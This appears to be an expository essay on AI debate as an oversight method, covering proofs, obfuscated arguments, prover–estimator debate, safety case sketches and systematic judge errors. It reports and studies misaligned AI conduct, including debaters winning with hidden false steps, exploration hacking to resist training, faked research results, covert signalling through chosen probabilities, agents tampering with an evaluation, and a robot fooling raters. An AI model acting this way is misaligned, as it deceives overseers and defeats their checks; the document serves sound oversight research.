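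Debate therefore recovers what a single prover loses. The proof in the 2018 paper starts from the fact that any PSPACE problem can be written as a game with a moderate number of moves. The answer is yes exactly when Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a next move, and so on, until a simple final test passes. The two debaters play this game, and the judge applies the final test once. Complexity theorists write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE. The result relativises, because if the test includes questions to H, the judge asks them and the rest of the argument stays the same.

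Chen and colleagues list three assumptions that come with adding a second debater: the two models have proper incentives to debate, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. The 2023 theorem weakens the requirement of equal ability, since the honest debater needs only enough computation to run M, but it still requires an honest debater. Chen and colleagues, and later Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, built single-prover proofs that relativise for programs whose output is robust to a small share of wrong answers from H.

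Another option would be to stop treating the judge as a black box. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgement, because it would more or less require reading the code that implements it. It is more plausible when an AI model that imitates human raters replaces the human judge, since its developers have its code and could in principle treat it as a circuit. But such a proof would be about the model's verdicts and would not show that people agree with them.

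### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Even one question to H could take a lot of work if the judge had to read a long transcript to find it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript together, that a verifier must read to decide correctly.

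Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads log s bits for Bob's choice and three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

No verifier can do much better. A verifier that reads at most k bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can look at fewer than 2^k different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the verifier must therefore read about 20 bits. Letting it choose at random would save at most a few.

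Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to show that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide, where n is the length of the input. They conclude that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is somewhat optimistic, because the constant depends on the problem. If checking the debate takes a circuit of n³ gates, their bound for the same input is 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

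In the 2026 theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power and an ordinary computation replaces human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge must also consult people about values. Each bit they count is also much smaller than a question in the 2023 model, where one query to H might require an expert to read a whole study.

### Which failures the theorem excludes

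The basic form of the 2023 theorem applies to any fixed H and any program M. If one debater plays the honest strategy, the other cannot make the verifier accept any answer other than the one M would give if it put every question to H. A dishonest debater cannot beat an honest opponent by hiding one false step among a million true ones, by computing for longer, or by producing a transcript too long for any person to read. These are serious worries about supervising capable AI systems, and the theorem removes them within its model.

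Several of the conditions don't depend on how good the judge is. Training has to produce a debater that plays the honest strategy and predicts H accurately. M also has to be the right program. If the researcher's criteria for a good caffeine study are bad, a perfect debate will still apply them faithfully. The honest debater has to be able to carry out all T steps, each small enough for a person to check.

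The limit on T is severe. Li and colleagues note that when an argument splits each claim into q sub-claims, down to a depth of d, the protocol needs only one human query but takes time proportional to q^d. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over five levels, Alice would have to write out about 9.5 billion claims.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that everything an AI does can be broken into steps that people can judge, because human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, and any ordinary computer can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But the number of steps can still be enormous. If the AI needs t steps and the version that people can judge needs t^100, a task of ten steps becomes one of 10^100. Debaters would then have to argue in larger steps, which allows obfuscated arguments, false arguments split into so many steps that neither debater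 can find the wrong step.

The claim that a debate proof confines failures to the judge is too strong. A failure could also come from the program, from a debater that does not play the honest strategy, or from a transcript that is impractical to write.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare debate with cryptographic protocols in general and treat human judgement as an oracle. The closer parallel with random oracle proofs is an inference from the form of the theorem. There, H corresponds to the random function, and the judge's errors correspond to the defects. Brown-Cohen and Irving do not claim that every failure must come from the judge.

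The basic debate theorem is stronger than a random oracle proof in one respect. It holds for each H separately, while the proof for full domain hash gives only an average guarantee over random functions. The theorem holds even if H is biased or both debaters have its complete code. It also holds if M contains a copy of H, which is the kind of trick that broke GKR. So nobody can construct a counterexample like that of Canetti and colleagues, in which a protocol is sound for an ideal H but unsound for every real one.

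This requires the real judge to answer the same question the same way every time or, in the extended version, to say yes with the same probability every time. Hash functions always do, but a person who is tired or swayed by Alice's wording may not.

The theorem holds for every H because it guarantees only the answer that M would reach by consulting H without limit. In the proof, "honest" means faithful to H. If most experts wrongly believed that a certain kind of trial was flawed, an honest Alice would have to write that it was flawed, and she would lose if she wrote the truth and Bob pointed to that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible in many ways and leave open whether debate can work when H answers some questions wrongly.

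## Failures that remain when the judge is perfect

In the basic debate theorem, an honest debater beats any liar by writing out every step of the work in terms a person can judge. When there are too many steps to write out, the debaters have to argue about larger claims and break down only the disputed ones, and a liar can then win even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

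The evidence for this first came from debates between people. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people argued about physics problems, such as the motion of a ball on a string, in front of human judges. By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found and countered several tricks that dishonest debaters used. One was to make a vague claim and choose its meaning later. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. The copy's answers would contradict the debater's unless the debater had settled on a meaning from the start.

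A perfect judge does not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses the subclaim to support the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. At least one is therefore almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which.

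A judge cannot reject every long argument that depends on many steps, because honest arguments are often like this too. Two honest arguments from these experiments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The steps that the judge checks are all correct in the honest case and almost all correct in the dishonest case.

Irving and others warned that the best play in a debate might take too much computation. Years later, Barnes and Christiano added that people could create this problem in ordinary-language debates, apparently for every physics question they studied.

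### A number with a hidden factor

Suppose the debaters are asked whether N is prime, where N is a 617-digit product of two secret primes of similar size. Both can quickly find out that it is not, using the same kind of test that shows 91 is not prime. If 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91, but it leaves 64. This calculation does not reveal the factors 7 and 13. For a well-chosen N of 617 digits, no publicly known method can find the factors in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

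Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. A number that is not prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, so she claims that N has none in that range. She then splits the range into 1,000 subranges, chosen so that a factor is about equally likely to be in any of them, and claims that each one contains no factor. Of these subclaims, 999 are true and one is false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob could reliably pick the false one at every stage of such a debate, he could use that ability to factor N.

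Bob has to name one of 1,000 subranges to dispute. Even if the judge always ruled correctly on that subrange, Bob would expose Alice's lie only about once in 1,000 debates. If the subrange were too large for the judge to check, Alice would split it into 1,000 more, and Bob's chance would fall to one in a million. Training that rewards the winner would therefore reward Alice almost every time she lied. Repeating the debate does not help much, since it would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her at the first level, more than the number of subranges to check.

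Bob could instead say there must be a mistake somewhere. But if that were enough to win, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long, correct argument the same way. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably tell the difference in this example, because a proof that the primality test works is much easier to check than a claim about the factors of N. They found no such difference in the physics arguments.

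### A second oracle

Theorists model this problem by adding a second oracle, D, to the human oracle H. D represents what the debaters have learned from data, including intuitions that no person shares. Each oracle can answer yes, no or "don't know". D gives the same answer as H whenever H answers yes or no, and it also answers some questions for which H returns "don't know". A person can check these additional answers only by breaking each one down into many smaller steps.

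Suppose a task takes 1,000 questions to D, and each answer takes 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. A full transcript would have a million steps. To save work, Alice could write down only the 1,000 answers, let Bob dispute one, and then justify that one in 1,000 steps, for a total of 2,000. This works if D answers every question correctly, because Bob can ask D the same questions and find the answer that Alice changed. If D answers "don't know" to every question, Alice can still write yes or no each time and get just one wrong. Bob then can't find the wrong answer without checking everything.

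This generic attack works with any H, including a perfect one, because Alice needs only correct answers from the judge. A theorist can therefore find it without data about real judges, and correcting people's biases would not stop it. The 2018 theory of debate did not cover it because a Bob with unlimited computing power could factor N and go straight to the false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify.

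One proposed defence lets Bob test whether Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy claims that every subrange is empty, Bob can prove it wrong. But this works only for problems that Bob can set with a known solution. If the question is whether some input makes a hash function return only zeros, Bob cannot prepare a solved example, because finding one is the hard problem. The copy might also recognise a test question and say that it does not know the answer.

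### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removes Bob's task of finding the false subclaim. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches Alice's answer.
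2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the original claim, Alice gains or loses points in proportion to the gap, depending on whether Alice named the right direction. "About right" scores nothing.
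4. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with, and they repeat the process for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true. Alice's score depends on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer, and again on whether Alice named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the example of the hidden factor, Bob knows that N is not prime, so he gives the claim that it is prime a probability of 0. He gives the first subclaim a probability of 999/1,000. If it is true, he gives the second 998/999, and so on. If the first 999 are all true, the factor must be in the last subrange, so he gives the last subclaim 0. The product of these probabilities is 0, which matches his original estimate.

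Alice therefore has to find a subclaim for which Bob's estimate is wrong. Suppose Alice picks the first subclaim and says that 0.999 is too low. Alice gains 0.001 of the stake if the subrange is empty and loses 0.999 of the stake if it contains the factor. An empty subrange is 999 times as likely, so on average Alice gains nothing. An obfuscated argument no longer benefits Alice, even though Bob still has no idea where the factor is.

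Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main facts about this game. First, if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, Alice can earn at least about 1/n on average, whatever Bob does, where n is the length of the question. Bob may lie for a while, but eventually he or the judge gives an accurate answer, and because the stakes rise each round, Alice then gains more than all the earlier losses. Second, if Alice often answers wrongly, Bob has a strategy that reduces Alice's average earnings accordingly. When Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice's best strategy therefore answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly, which is more than 96% when ε = 0.01.

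### Stability and its cost

The definition of a stable argument also uses ε. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims change by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ε/2. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks each subclaim is 90% likely and should therefore think the main claim is, say, 95% likely.

Majority voting can reduce error. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But in a long chain of steps that must all be correct, small errors add up, as in the 2023 protocol. A dishonest Bob could make a true conclusion look very unlikely while keeping every estimate nearly right, so Alice would gain little by exposing the error in any one of them.

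An ordinary mathematical proof is unstable in this sense, because one wrong step can invalidate it. An honest Alice who has only such an argument may be unable to win. The protocol then gives no useful answer, but it does not reward a false one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by finding enough independent evidence for each human judgement and taking a vote. The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. For example, three news reports may all repeat the same mistaken press release. Anyone who uses voting to get stability therefore needs independence for safety as well as usefulness.

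The proof also allows Bob a great deal of computation. With q subclaims per round, he may need a number of operations proportional to 2^(2q), because he has to track every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty. It does not grow with the length of the question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues can treat it as a constant, but it could be enormous. For the 96% guarantee, when the full human-readable argument has about n² steps, the formula makes q roughly 1.3 million if its unstated constant is 1. Bob may have a much simpler strategy in particular cases, as he does with the hidden factor, but the general theorem does not provide a practical one.

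The proof also doesn't show how to find such a Bob, only that one exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is supposed to settle.

Bob must also know about as much as Alice. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models, and that a stronger or very different Alice could use arguments Bob could not defend against.

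### A limit on cleverer rules

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

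Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has more than a one in four chance of picking a paper she got wrong if he chooses one of the 66 at random. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules can reject this second argument without anyone knowing whether it is correct.

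With a one in four chance at each of five levels, Bob exposes a false claim at least once in 1,024 debates on average. About 3,100 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it, while the full argument contains about 9.5 billion claims. Bob does not need to know which answers are false or what strategy Alice is using. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions.

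Li and colleagues then proved that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. For an argument with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8ρ^d questions. If the answers about the 1,000 subranges could come only from such a black box, ρ would be 1,000, so checking Alice's argument would take at least 800 questions at the first level alone. A primality test avoids this by using a different argument, but no change to the rules of debate can allow fragile arguments in general to be checked with few questions. The single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues need a similar condition.

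### How often stable arguments exist

Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that the theory does not settle how many important questions have stable arguments. In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, asked why the work was not a bigger advance, given that obfuscation could now make debate less useful but not unsafe. Barnes replied that usefulness had always been the problem, since a judge can already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

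Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a judgement even if the expert can't write down an argument that a layperson could check. A model that learned to translate by reading huge amounts of text in two languages, with no translations between them, may be in the same position.

Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious anyway of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and fails if any of them is wrong. This seems right for a literature review, but it is less convincing for software, where a single bad line can cause a disaster. Alice could support a program with many tests, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, but the tests may all miss the same bug. If the protocol often gives no answer, developers may instead use a system that gives an unchecked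 one.

There is little evidence from trained models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long passages, with stronger models as the judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average score was mostly negative. In a sample debate with a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

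Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not a result of using small models. Their experiments cannot show this, because they used only small models and short debates. Even the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and they say their results do not refute the theory. The results do show that training can fail to teach models to respond to a game's incentives, even when those incentives are right.

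### What else has to go right

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would need besides a good protocol. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours, do what would take a person one or two weeks, and send back a paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

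A debate theorem supports the claim that an agent playing the game as intended will rarely give wrong answers if the human judgements are good enough. The developer must also show that training has produced an agent that plays this way. Training could get stuck on a worse strategy that no small adjustment improves.

A model could also interfere with training on purpose. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outputs it tries, so training cannot reinforce a good objection that Bob never makes. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately changes what it tries during training in order to influence the result. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) gave the first experimental evidence that language models can resist training in this way, using models deliberately taught to do so. In a debate, Bob might withhold the one objection that would expose Alice. Even a perfect judge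 would then accept her wrong answer, because it can only judge the arguments it hears.

Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards in this way, but say nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One suggestion is to hold Alice's strategy fixed and keep training Bob against it. If Alice's score barely falls, Alice was probably already playing well. But the same model may play both roles, so Bob might also be passing up rewards.

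Good behaviour must also last after training ends. The agent may meet unfamiliar tasks, or it may have behaved well during training only to avoid being changed. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates and the training while the agent is in use. A separate copy of the model would check each finished paper in several debates, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a bad paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, one in 100,000 would pass all five of five debates. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so the real figure could be much higher.

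Finally, the remaining errors must be tolerable. If debate limits the agent to mistakes in 1% of its actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a session can make about ten mistakes. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that these could be the ten most harmful mistakes available, so the argument works only if successful sabotage takes more than ten. Over 100 sessions, the agent could make 1,000 mistakes, so the developer must stop it from coordinating across sessions. The argument fails where one mistake could cause a catastrophe. Even for the safer setting, Buhl and colleagues did not think a developer could make a strong case with 2025 techniques.

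A judge who is right about every individual claim can also miss some flaws. Alice might use "significant" to mean statistically detectable in one subclaim and large enough to matter in another. Each subclaim could then be true while the conclusion that combines them is false. Cross-examination can catch this kind of inconsistency, but prover–estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

A debater can pursue another aim even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the 2023 protocol in which Alice states probabilities. The verifier accepts small errors in them, so Alice can use her choice among acceptable numbers to convey information unrelated to the question. Each choice reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing the verdict. Holland and colleagues propose an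 extra check for persistent deviations, which limits this strategy but gives the verifier more work. Similarly, an agent writing a research paper could report only true findings but select and order them to favour a conclusion of its own.

All these arguments assume that the agent affects the world only through outputs that the debates examine. Buhl and colleagues treat malicious code and escape from the data centre as threats that need separate arguments. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents had tampered with an evaluation the previous month through channels that debate proofs do not model.

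## The view that the judge's errors are the main difficulty

Suppose the debaters play honestly, the arguments are stable, and the agent can affect the world only through outputs that the debates examine. Debate then gives the answer that people would have reached by judging every step themselves. Some critics think most of the danger would remain, because people get many questions wrong in ways that an AI system can learn to predict.

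### Mistakes that training can find

Random mistakes by raters do surprisingly little harm. Suppose each image in a set of handwritten digits has 21 labels, one correct and twenty picked at random from the ten digits. On average, an image of a 7 then has three labels for 7 and two for every other digit, so the right label is still the most common. Neural networks can learn to recognize digits from data like this. But if most raters mistake a certain style of 7 for a 1, collecting more labels only strengthens the network's prediction that it is a 1.

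In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict ratings as well as possible will learn these errors too, and a system that searches for the highest rating will tend to find cases where the errors raise the rating. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

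Yudkowsky also thinks people have weaknesses that nobody could list in advance. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they don't know. People understand their own minds poorly, so a much more capable system might influence a judge in ways the judge would not recognise even after seeing them. A high rating can also come from deceiving or replacing the raters, so it is not a reliable sign that the system did what they wanted.

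Yudkowsky's conclusion that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters concerns an extreme case. Today's language models get many of their abilities from predicting text before any training on ratings, so how far they exploit raters should depend on how hard developers train them to please people. But the robot hand was a very simple system, and it still learned to fool its raters.

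On this view, confining failures to the judge only restates the problem. The original worry was that AI systems would learn to produce what people approve of instead of what is right, and a debate theorem still relies on people's approval of the disputed step. The view is partly correct. The theorem covers mistakes that experts make for lack of time, but not those they make even when they look carefully.

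Yudkowsky has since asked how a foundation could train an AI to say that the foundation's forecasts were groundless if its judges always gave the prize to a reassuring essay. Debate offers a partial answer. Judges who would reject the conclusion might accept each small step towards it, and a debater who disputes the conclusion has to name a step that is wrong. This helps if the judges are biased in how they combine the steps, but not if they are biased in how they assess each step.

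### A limited number of errors in unknown places

Debate researchers accept that the judge's errors are a serious problem. UK AISI notes that its safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes replacing the perfect judge with one who makes a limited number of errors.

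Elsewhere, Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full computation, with every question put to people, would be safe even if it were disturbed slightly. The second is whether training debaters leads to the same result as that computation. Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe, in which case reproducing its result through debate doesn't help. Irving's example is AI-run safety research, where people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

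The proposal starts with a program that would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is not safe with the errors people really make. Irving then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.01%, H is wrong on at most 100 of them, and nobody has to know which ones. Developers can deal separately with any errors they know about.

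Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Irving adds one power for Bob.

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some of the questions H could receive. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. Whenever someone puts a marked question to H, Bob can replace H's answer with any answer he likes.

A debater who is allowed to falsify the judge's answers can also correct them. Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she could win an ordinary debate only because H is wrong on certain questions. Those questions make up at most a fraction ε of μ, so Bob can mark all of them and replace the wrong answers with the right ones. The debate then proceeds as if H made no errors, and Alice loses. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any changes to a fraction ε of the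 answers.

In the caffeine review, suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions about whether a particular study supports a particular conclusion, and ε is 0.5%. Bob can then rewrite 50 answers. If 260 of the 400 studies support Alice's claim, Bob can reduce the count to 210, which is still a majority, so Alice wins. If 230 support it, Bob can reduce the count to 180, and Alice loses although the claim is true by the program's own standard. A loss for Alice therefore doesn't prove that the claim is false. To check, the developer could run a second debate in which Alice defends the opposite claim, and treat the question as unresolved if she loses both.

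Bob's rule has to cover every question anyone might ask, so in practice it is far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the topic of the debate. The debaters ask Cliff whether the rule marks a question, and they reset him to his saved state each time so that his answers cannot depend on how the debate is going. The verifier draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many. When ε is 0.01%, this takes tens of thousands of questions, but Cliff is an AI model, so answering them takes little compute.

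Cliff would have to work out in advance which answers to reject, which could be very hard. Irving considered building up the rule for rejecting answers during the debate but did not see how, because different parts of an argument can involve overlapping questions to H. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee would hold if the debaters had limited computing power, since Bob could then use only rules that he can describe efficiently. Yudkowsky's description of human error is mildly encouraging here, because if the errors are regular and have short descriptions, a trained Bob might be able to describe them too.

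### Which questions the judge receives

The assumption about ε means little until someone specifies μ. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution (the questions people normally receive) from the induced distribution (the questions the judge receives once the debaters have been trained to win).

Suppose one in 10,000 of the questions people normally receive asks whether a striking result in one subgroup of a study is real. People always say yes, wrongly, and get every other question right, so their error rate on the natural distribution is 0.01%. If trained debaters make the subgroup questions 100 times as common, the judge is wrong 1% of the time. If they make them 10,000 times as common, the judge receives nothing else and is always wrong. In general, if the error rate on the natural distribution is ε and debaters make no question more than k times as common, the judge's error rate is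 at most kε. When ε is 0.01% and k is 10,000, the bound is 100% and there is no guarantee.

A factor of 10,000 is plausible. In the basic debate protocol, the verifier puts at most one question to H, and the debaters' moves determine which one. A debater who has found one type of question that people get wrong can try to steer every debate towards it.

In theory, Bob's new power solves this if the limit on his rule refers to the natural distribution. The subgroup questions make up only 0.01% of that distribution, so Bob could mark them all and correct every one, however often they came up. But he could do the same to any other small group of questions. If an honest argument depends entirely on rare questions, Bob can rewrite all the answers it needs, and Alice cannot win.

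If the limit refers to the induced distribution instead, Bob can rewrite only one in 10,000 of the questions that debaters ask, which is too few to correct a judge who gets most of them wrong. A developer who relies on this version must assume that people are almost always right about questions that debaters chose in order to win. As Irving points out, developers can find the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the questions. They may not know the natural distribution, and the low error rate is still an assumption under either one.

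A developer could compare the two distributions and refuse to rely on debate where they differ too much. But people may most need an AI's help with the questions they rarely face.

### Two objections from Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, asked in a comment on the proposal how anyone could set ε. Many of the questions people would want H to answer have no true answers to compare with H's.

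Irving gave two replies. In some cases, a developer can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time, and can use those answers to estimate ε if μ is known. Alternatively, a developer can set ε by what is practical, raising it until the AI stops making progress on the task and then lowering it slightly, though Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing".

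The expert team would find errors that people make through haste or ignorance, but not errors that the experts share. To show with 95% confidence that H's error rate is below 0.01%, the team would also have to check about 30,000 random answers and find no mistakes. From the practical method, the developer would learn how many errors the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, which might be far fewer than people make.

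Dai's other objection replaced the human judge with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do. Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ makes all programs equally likely. The oracle's relevant answers cover only a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can mark every one of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant this was to human judges, and Irving's reply did not discuss it.

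It seems quite relevant, because the caffeine review has the same problem. If μ covered a million questions instead of 10,000, Bob could rewrite 5,000 answers, including all 400 about the studies in the review. Dai's example requires Bob to choose his rule after seeing the question, which the version with Cliff allows. If Bob had to choose first, Alice would find it easier to win, but winning would prove less, because Bob might have used up his allowed errors on ones that turned out not to matter.

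A developer could instead choose a narrower μ, such as only questions about caffeine studies, and let Bob rewrite 0.5% of those. This would leave most of an honest argument intact. But the developer would have to assume that people are right at least 99.5% of the time on this topic and on every other topic for which the developer uses debate. Critics who expect people's errors to cluster in particular topics would reject that assumption.

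Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a theory of human error would need much more than one number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and many of these mistakes are close to random. But someone who manipulates or flatters a judge can produce mistakes in a chosen direction. A judge's accuracy on a question may therefore depend on what the debaters have already said, and no fixed distribution of questions captures that dependence.

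### Proofs that tolerate a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues also rely on computations that can withstand some wrong answers, but they use this property to do without the second debater. They call a program ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of H's answers leaves its output the same. The fraction is taken over the questions the program asks in a single run, not over a distribution of everything people might be asked. The definition allows for a changed answer to alter which questions the program asks later.

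Their simplest protocol for a robust program works as follows.

1. The prover runs the program, records every question to H with its answer, and sends the verifier a short hash that commits it to the whole list.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the program, with the answers on this list, produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to H.
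4. The verifier accepts if H gives the same answers.

Suppose a program asks a million questions and tolerates 1% wrong answers. The prover would have to falsify more than 10,000 answers to change the output. With 200 random checks, the verifier would miss every false answer at most about 13% of the time, and with 600 checks about 0.25% of the time. People therefore answer a few hundred questions instead of a million. If the program tolerates only 0.01% wrong answers, even the basic protocol needs 20,000 checks.

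This protocol assumes that the prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues have another protocol that works against provers with unlimited power, but if the program's questions come in d rounds, each depending on earlier answers, the verifier needs roughly d times as many checks.

In the theorem, a wrong answer is one that differs from H's, so a mistake by H counts as correct. But a robust program can also tolerate some of the judge's mistakes. If people are wrong on 0.4% of the program's questions and the prover falsifies another 0.5%, a program that tolerates 1% still gives the output it would have given with a perfect judge. The verifier also chooses at random which questions to check, so the prover cannot direct the checks to questions that people tend to get wrong. The prover may still be able to write the contract or research paper that the questions are about, and can learn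 to write it in a way that misleads people.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right would not mean much. But their opening example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, does not meet this requirement, since a single wrong answer can change the result.

They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. Like voting on several pieces of evidence, this works well only when the mistakes are independent. If 80% of people share a misconception about a question, the majority answer from five people will be wrong about 94% of the time. Asking more people then makes the wrong answer more likely, as it did with the misread 7.

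Chen and colleagues also found a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, provided that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. They suggest using it to check work that relies on a database, which can always be extended to such a polynomial. The verifier has to ask for the polynomial's value at a random point, which neither an ordinary search engine nor, as with Shamir's proof, a person could supply.

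The proofs do not establish which realistic tasks are robust enough for them to apply. The protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the program, so they do not cover tasks that people do not know how to do.

### Judges and evidence that share a flaw

Majority votes and repeated checks are less useful when people make the same mistakes. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control, warns that people's biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. Asking the same person next week or a different person today may therefore produce the same error. One of the problems the fund wants researchers to work on is whether the estimator in prover–estimator debate could block questions that exploit such a bias.

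*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where this matters a great deal. An AI company uses its current agent to study whether the next one is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The company can't safely test this by giving the new agent a chance to cause serious harm, so it relies on indirect evidence and has to judge how much that evidence shows, which people often get wrong.

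Even if every paper the agent produces is sound in itself, the company can still make mistakes when combining them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next agent is not scheming but share an assumption about how such agents work. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each paper will be reassuring if the agent is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that all ten papers would then be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability of scheming after ten reassuring papers is then about 9%, and further papers based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

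Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols do not deal with this adequately. Debate as first proposed breaks a claim into a deductive argument, which offers no obvious way to represent the links between ten uncertain findings. Prover–estimator debate lets Bob's probability for one subclaim depend on the earlier ones, so he can represent a shared assumption if he notices it, but the protocol has no way to check for one he misses.

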